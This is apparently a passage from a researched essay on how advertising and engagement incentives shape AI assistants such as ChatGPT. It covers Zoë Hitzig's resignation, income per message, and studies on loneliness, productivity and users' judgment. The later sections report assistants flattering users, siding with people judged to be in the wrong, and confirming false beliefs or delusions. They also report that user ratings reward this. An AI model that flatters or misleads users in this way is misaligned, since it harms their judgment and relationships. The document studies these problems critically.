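This arrangement makes it hard for a particular advertiser to buy a particular answer. It protects less well against slower influence, because people still train the answering model and choose which version to release. If a version that mentioned products more readily brought in more ad income, and managers saw that figure when they compared candidates, ads would shape answers even with no connection between the ad system and the answering model. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business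 Model* raises a related worry about models tuned to earn advertising revenue. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI does this, and it would break the company's principle on answers.

### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the week the ads began and explained why in a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted. She objected to building an ad business on what she called an archive of human candor. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, partly because they believed it had no ulterior motive. She did not object to advertising as such, since AI is expensive to run and ads can pay for access.

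Hitzig expected the first version of the ads to follow OpenAI's principles. She worried about later versions, because the company was creating strong incentives to override its own rules. She cited Facebook as a precedent, which had promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes, then ended the votes. The Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes presented as giving people more control had made private information public. Hitzig also thought the erosion of OpenAI's principles might already have begun, citing reports that the company optimized for daily active users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic".

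That last step goes beyond the evidence from the GPT-4o update, which doesn't show that anyone made the model flattering to raise daily use. But the Code Orange memo supports the first half of her claim, since it made daily active users an explicit goal.

She offered three alternatives to choosing between ads and high prices:

- **Cross-subsidy:** businesses that use AI for work people once did would pay a surcharge to fund free access, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural service.
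- **Binding oversight:** a board with independent experts and users' representatives would decide which conversations OpenAI may use for targeting.
- **A data trust:** a cooperative with a legal duty to its members would control their data. Hitzig's model is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health records.

The first is close to what Altman described in 2024. It depends on business customers accepting the surcharge when a rival might not charge one. The other two would not reduce OpenAI's need for money, but they would let someone outside the company enforce a promise.

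OpenAI defends its ads by arguing that they widen access to AI. Altman made this case in February 2026 in response to Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials against ads in AI. *OpenAI COO says ads will be ‘an iterative process’* quotes him as writing that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the whole United States, and that Anthropic sells an expensive product to "rich people". Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, asked critics to give the company a few months. In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that people rarely dismissed them. It did not explain how it measured trust. A low dismissal rate can mean that people like the ads or that they ignore them.

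Altman's argument is serious because a student who can't pay $20 a month gains a lot from free access. But Hitzig accepted ads for the same reason and asked who would enforce the rules, a question Altman's argument leaves unanswered.

Events since then partly support her view. OpenAI has kept the wording of its main principles and still labels the ads, but it now uses more information to choose them. In January the company described ads based on the current conversation, and by February it was also using past chats and past responses to ads. In August it mentioned "custom audiences", a tool that helps advertisers reach chosen groups of customers, and plans for businesses to interact with people "in more native ways". None of this breaks a stated rule, because users can turn personalization off. The change has been gradual, as she predicted, but ten months is too short to show where it will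 lead.

### Anthropic, Google and what outsiders can check

Anthropic has made the simplest promise about ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, a 2026 survey of the field, lists its terms: no sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, no influence by advertisers on Claude's answers, and no product placements that the user didn't ask for. In its constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic also asks Claude not to encourage heavy use or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. That rule covers Claude's conduct but not which metrics Anthropic uses to choose between versions of Claude. Anthropic also gives up less revenue by refusing ads than OpenAI would, because, as Hitzig notes, Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy.

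Google's position in early 2026 was less firm. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google insisted it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. That wording left Google free to add ads later without breaking a promise. Google already sells ads above, below and in some countries inside AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Ads inside the summaries were still rare in November 2025, when a check of 25,000 searches found them in about 13 (0.052 percent).

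Outsiders have begun to test some of these commitments. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit by Emma Lurie and three other researchers, who created 91 simulated accounts from neighborhoods with different incomes and racial makeup. In more than 127,000 conversations, they collected 3,602 ads, about one for every 35 conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answers. Accounts from poorer areas saw more ads, and the odds of seeing one fell by about 2 percent for each extra $1,000 in household income, or about a third for an extra $20,000. The researchers could not tell whether this came from advertisers' targeting, the topics of the chats or something else.

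| Commitment | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: judge ChatGPT by whether people did what they came for | Very little until OpenAI publishes a measure |
| OpenAI: label ads and keep them apart from answers | Most of it, with simulated accounts |
| OpenAI: no ads for under-18s or near health and politics during the test | Topics, yes; how often OpenAI misjudges a real user's age, no |
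| OpenAI: ads do not influence answers | Part of it, by comparing answers with and without ads |
| OpenAI: keep conversations private from advertisers | Little without access to the companies' data |
| OpenAI: do not optimize for time spent | Almost nothing, since it concerns training rewards and launch decisions |
| Anthropic: no ads in Claude | Anyone who uses Claude can look |
| Anthropic: Claude should not encourage unhealthy reliance | Its replies, for example to users who say goodbye |
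| Google: no current plans for ads in Gemini | Whether ads have appeared, but not what Google plans |

The option to turn ads off on the free plan would let researchers put the same questions to free accounts with and without ads and compare how often the answers recommend advertisers. A difference would be evidence that ads influence the answers. If researchers found no difference, they could rule out a direct effect on individual conversations, but not a change in training that affected both groups.

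The commitments that most directly concern engagement are the hardest to check. To test OpenAI's pledge on time spent, an auditor would need to see which signals the company rewards in training and which figures its managers compare before a launch. She would still learn nothing about return visits, which the pledge doesn't cover.

### Who pays for the next message

The pressure to raise engagement depends on how much a company gains from each additional post or message. On social media this is fairly simple to work out, because further scrolling brings up more ads and serving another post costs almost nothing. It is harder to work out for an assistant, because each new answer has to be computed and the company has several kinds of customer.

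| Source of income | What the customer pays for | Effect of one more message on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription, from $8 to $200 a month in January 2026 | A month of access | Lowers it, unless the message helps persuade the user to renew or upgrade |
| Business access charged by use | The amount of computing used | Raises it, as long as the customer thinks the result worth buying |
| Ads charged per thousand showings | An ad on the screen | Raises it if the message brings another ad |
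| Ads charged per click | A click | Raises it only if the message makes a click more likely |

Subscriptions are the strongest evidence against the parallel with social media. A subscriber on the $20 plan pays the same whether she sends 50 messages a month or 500, so OpenAI would rather solve her problem in 50. OpenAI made this argument in August 2025, writing that people who find ChatGPT useful will subscribe for the long term. Business customers can also check results, for example by counting how many support requests an assistant resolves. But customers who pay by use pay for computing rather than results, and a long-winded answer costs them more. Their main protection is that they can measure the work and switch to another provider.

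Computing capacity is also scarce. The Digital Voice's *Ads are coming to ChatGPT. Do brands want in?* reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's growth "directly tracks available compute". When capacity is short, a casual chat on the free plan uses machines that could be serving a paying customer.

Ads can reverse that calculation for free users. The average ad income from a message is:

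income per message = share of messages with an ad × chance of a click × price per click

Suppose one message in 30 carries an ad, one ad in 100 gets a click, and advertisers pay $3 per click. The average message then earns a tenth of a cent. If answering it costs two-tenths of a cent, OpenAI loses money on every extra message. If one message in ten carries an ad, the average message earns three-tenths of a cent, which is enough to make a profit. Cheaper computing would have a similar effect. The click rate and the cost of answering are invented, but the example shows that this cost gives OpenAI a reason to limit engagement only while it exceeds what a message can earn.

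The latest figures suggest that ads were still a small part of OpenAI's business. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the company reported on August 31 that ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. Its total revenue had already passed an annual rate of $20 billion in 2025, so unless that total has since fallen, ads supplied less than 5 percent. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so ads brought in about $1 per user per year, although many users saw no ads. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. For now OpenAI gains far more by turning a free user into a subscriber than by keeping her talking. But a free user has to keep coming back before she is likely to subscribe, so the pursuit of subscriptions is also a reason to raise the return rate.

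Pay-per-click pricing also weakens the reason to prolong conversations. By August most campaigns paid by the click or aimed at an outcome such as a sale. An hour of talk about a breakup would earn little, while a two-minute question about laptops could earn several dollars. Microsoft found a similar pattern in ads on its Copilot assistant. PPC Land cites company research in which people clicked on ads 73 percent more often than in ordinary search, even though their path to a purchase was a third shorter. Microsoft has an interest in this result because it sells the ads, but the result fits the way people shop. A company that funds its assistant through clicks has an incentive to make it steer people toward buying things, and measuring time spent would not reveal this.

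In November 2025 Altman said that ads on Google depend on "Google doing badly", since a perfect first answer would leave no reason to click on an ad. The bug that raised Bing's revenue supports his argument, which applies equally to a ChatGPT answer with an ad beneath it. Google told investors that its AI features were increasing the number of searches and so creating "more opportunities for monetization", but the bug at Bing had also increased the number of searches.

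At the end of 2026, OpenAI seemed to have more ad space than advertisers to fill it. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that the company had turned to two outside firms whose software lets advertisers bid for space. It had also cut its prices. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a test that puts several advertisers under one answer. While some ad space goes unsold, a longer conversation mostly adds more of it and uses more computing. The incentive to keep free users talking will grow if advertisers begin to compete for that space.

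## What assistants do for their users and to them

A company that earns more when people send more messages does its users no harm as long as the messages help them. OpenAI has published a good deal about what people use ChatGPT for, and since 2025 researchers have run experiments on how assistants affect their users. Together, these findings partly answer whether people's approval and repeated use are good signs that an assistant has helped them.

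### What people bring to ChatGPT

In 2025 OpenAI's economists and David Deming, a Harvard economist, used automated tools to sort 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that three-quarters of the conversations were about practical guidance, finding information, or writing. People asked for information or advice in 49 percent of messages, and in 40 percent they asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as a draft, a plan or code. The other 11 percent were mostly personal reflection, exploration and play. About 70 percent of use was unrelated to work.

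Most people therefore bring their own questions and tasks to ChatGPT. Only 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, according to a later paper that cites the study. But that category is narrow, and a woman's request for help answering her angry brother could easily be counted as "writing" or "practical guidance" instead.

OpenAI treats deepening use as a sign that people keep finding new benefits. In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), it reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The data follow a sample of accounts opened from mid-October 2025 to the end of May 2026, so only people who joined before December could have reached six months. The count of task types is cumulative, so it can't fall, and a single attempt is enough to add one. OpenAI doesn't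 specify whether people who stopped using ChatGPT count as sending zero messages. If they don't, the average rises whenever a casual user leaves, as could happen with Meta's measure of engagement depth.

Even if the 50 percent figure is accurate, it could mean that people found more uses for a good tool or that they formed a habit, as participants in the self-control experiment had with social media. The wider range of tasks favors the first explanation, because habit alone wouldn't lead someone to move from recipes to spreadsheets. Neither figure shows whether the assistant did those tasks correctly.

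### Four weeks of daily conversation

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a 28-day experiment on how regular chatbot use affects people (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups.

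The most worrying result was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. This held even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores.

However, the researchers randomized the kind of chatbot people used, not how long they used it. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. Participants became slightly less lonely on average and also socialized slightly less, but every group used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the study can't show much about someone who talks to ChatGPT for three hours every night.

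The differences between the assigned groups are stronger evidence, and they don't simply depend on how much people used the chatbot. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 minutes for people using text. Yet at typical levels of use, the voice group was less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than the text group. These advantages faded with longer daily use. The researchers also adjusted for time spent, which weakens the comparison because the voice had changed how long people talked.

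Among heavier users, people assigned to practical subjects, such as the history of technology, became more emotionally dependent than those who could talk about anything. Fang and colleagues suggest that some of these people may have come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and problem-solving rather than for comfort, but they did not test this explanation.

### Two weeks without assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, added the comparison that the MIT study lacked. They recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to stop using AI assistants, much as Allcott and colleagues had paid people to leave Facebook. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for two weeks and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI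 services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

Eighty-four percent of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than company, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the other group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Mood and general well-being did not measurably change. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

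One explanation is that people went back to asking each other for help. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. But only 7.7 percent of the written answers mentioned this, and 42 percent reported little or no change in social life.

Several features of the study call for caution. Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects of at least 0.3, three times what they found, although surveying people repeatedly made the estimate more precise. Participants knew which group they were in, and someone paid $80 to give up AI may expect to feel better for it. In the two-week group, 86 percent completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the others, but adjusting for this gave similar results. Self-reports may also be unreliable. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI less than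 the others, but there was no significant difference among those who shared their ChatGPT logs.

The effect did not depend on how many minutes a day people used ChatGPT. It was larger for people who had held an account longer, perhaps because they had built the assistant into more of their routines. If so, reminders to take a break during long sessions will do little to reduce it, since the lost conversation with a colleague may have been a two-minute question that ChatGPT answered in ten seconds.

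### Gains at work

People who gave up assistants did not work significantly longer or shorter hours, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much they got done. Other experiments have measured output. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and graders scored their work 18 percent higher. Cui and colleagues combined three company experiments covering 4,867 software developers and found that those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks, with a wide margin of error. Both studies tested tools far weaker than today's.

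These gains are much larger than the change in loneliness. They come from comparisons with people who didn't have the tool, so they don't depend on whether users liked it. They are the best evidence that repeated use often reflects real help. A developer who finishes more work with an assistant has a good reason to use it every day. Zhao and colleagues cite such benefits when they argue that giving up AI altogether is neither practical nor desirable.

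The results of the work trials and the deactivation experiment can both be true. A worker who asks ChatGPT instead of a colleague saves time for both of them, but the two talk less. The trials also measured tasks whose results someone could grade or count, which is seldom possible when a user asks whether she treated a friend badly.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with people on questions of that kind and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, and their developers have since replaced many of them.

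They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such answers. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right, with the flattering reply | Willingness to make amends, with the flattering reply |
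|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an endorsement. Neither a friendlier tone nor being told that an AI had written the reply changed these judgments, although people trusted the reply less and rated it lower when it was attributed to an AI than when the same reply was attributed to a human.

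People rated the flattering version's answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted it more. In the live chat, they also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13 percent higher. A company that compared the two chatbots by ratings and return visits would probably choose the flattering one, even though it left people less willing to apologize. OpenAI's A/B test had also favored a flattering model in April 2025.

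The experiments probably overstate how much users would dislike honest advice. In the live study, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the fuller method section in an earlier version of their paper. Few good advisers talk that way about an ambiguous quarrel. No group got a neutral adviser, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. Participants may therefore have preferred flattery partly because they disliked being condemned, and the critic may have widened the difference in willingness to apologize by making people feel guiltier. Nobody had established who was at fault in the live study's quarrels, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The study also recorded only what people said they would do after one conversation.

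### Conversations that may weaken people's judgment

An Anthropic-led study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for such effects in ordinary use. The researchers had Claude models rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to find exchanges that could give users a false picture of reality, replace their moral judgment with the assistant's, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their own values.

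Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might, for example, confirm a delusion, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Cases rated moderate or severe were concentrated in personal subjects. They made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those on health and wellness, but less than 1 percent of those on software development, the largest category of use.

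These ratings concern the effects a conversation could have on a person, and there is less evidence of actual effects. In 0.048 percent of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a false belief. In another 0.018 percent, they had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Some wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chat to report that its advice went wrong. Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated ratings, but it is hard to distinguish help from undue influence. For example, a shy man who asks Claude to word a dinner invitation may simply be glad of the help.

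The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down since late 2024. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average where users had come to believe something false, but well below average where they had already acted on the advice and shown signs of regret. This suggests that people can recognize a message they should not have sent, but not a mistaken belief they still hold. The evidence on how opinions change over time is only indirect, because the ratings come from different conversations rather than from the same users rating the same advice twice.

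The share of rated conversations with such problems rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. People may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with Claude. Or better models may have made fewer plain errors for people to complain about, so that personal conversations became a larger share of those they rated.

Training on a more careful measure of preference would not have solved the problem. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a decision or confirm a doubtful belief, then picked the best of up to 32 answers with one of Anthropic's reward models, which had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers this way did not much change how often troubling ones appeared. That is better than the thumbs ratings, which favored troubling conversations, but a developer who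 wants fewer of them has to train against them directly.

### Signs of psychosis and attachment

The most serious cases are the hardest to count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

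Small detection errors matter a lot at such low rates. Suppose that 500 people in a million show signs of psychosis, and that a detector finds 400 of them but wrongly flags one in 3,000 of the others. It flags 733 people, or about 0.07 percent of the million, and 333 of them are false alarms. A slightly stricter detector would produce fewer false alarms but miss more people who need help. OpenAI acknowledges this tradeoff and warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods change. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were acceptable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

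Even exact counts would not show what ChatGPT had caused. Some people develop psychosis without ever using a chatbot, and a person who is already unwell may turn to one because it is available at 3 a.m. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know how often similar people become ill without using ChatGPT.

### Five ways to measure helpfulness

Developers could judge an assistant by several measures, and this evidence gives some idea of how well each would work.

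| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant rating | Confusing, rude or obviously wrong answers | Flattery, errors the user can't detect, later consequences | Almost nothing |
| Return rate | An assistant that people find useless or annoying | Whether they come back for help, praise or out of habit | Almost nothing, plus days or weeks of waiting |
| Task success | Code that fails, unresolved support requests, wrong answers | Questions without a checkable answer; tasks that the user will regret | Tests or expert graders for each kind of task |
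| Judgment after a delay | Advice that turned out badly | False beliefs the user still holds; changes she hasn't noticed | Surveys that many people ignore |
| Outcome against a control group | Effects that users can't perceive or attribute to the assistant | Rare harms, slow effects, differences hidden by the average | Weeks of work, payments and participants who drop out |

Instant ratings can also fail to reward a safeguard. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT notice a risk that becomes clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. The summaries did no damage to ordinary conversations, but a company that chose features by ratings alone would have had no reason to add them.

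Task success is the measure closest to the usability standard of the 1980s, and it works well for much of what people do with assistants, but it depends on who defines the task. If a man asks for a furious message to his sister and gets one, the assistant has succeeded by this measure. Asking him a week later whether he is glad he sent it would be a better test. That question is easy to send, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't, and by then he may blame his sister rather than the message for how things turned out.

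Asking users later would probably not have revealed the effect on loneliness. Few people could know that they would have been slightly less lonely without ChatGPT, because they can't observe their lives without it. Only a comparison with a control group can show this, and the groups have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in a single survey, researchers need about 1,570 people in each group. Switching between two versions of an assistant will usually have a smaller effect than having an assistant at all. If that effect is 0.02 standard deviations, researchers need about 39,000 people in each group.

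Those numbers are large for a university but small for OpenAI. Payments in the deactivation experiment would have totaled about $40,000 if everyone had finished and followed the rules. A company already runs A/B tests, so it could compare two versions without paying anyone to give up the assistant. It could survey both groups a month later about their decisions, their relationships and what they got done.

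Time is the bigger obstacle, because a month-long test is slow when rivals release new models every few weeks. But a company could release a new version, keep a small group of users on the old one for comparison, and use the results for the next release. In the MIT study, which was close to this design, OpenAI researchers helped compare three forms of ChatGPT over four weeks and measured loneliness and dependence as well as minutes of use.
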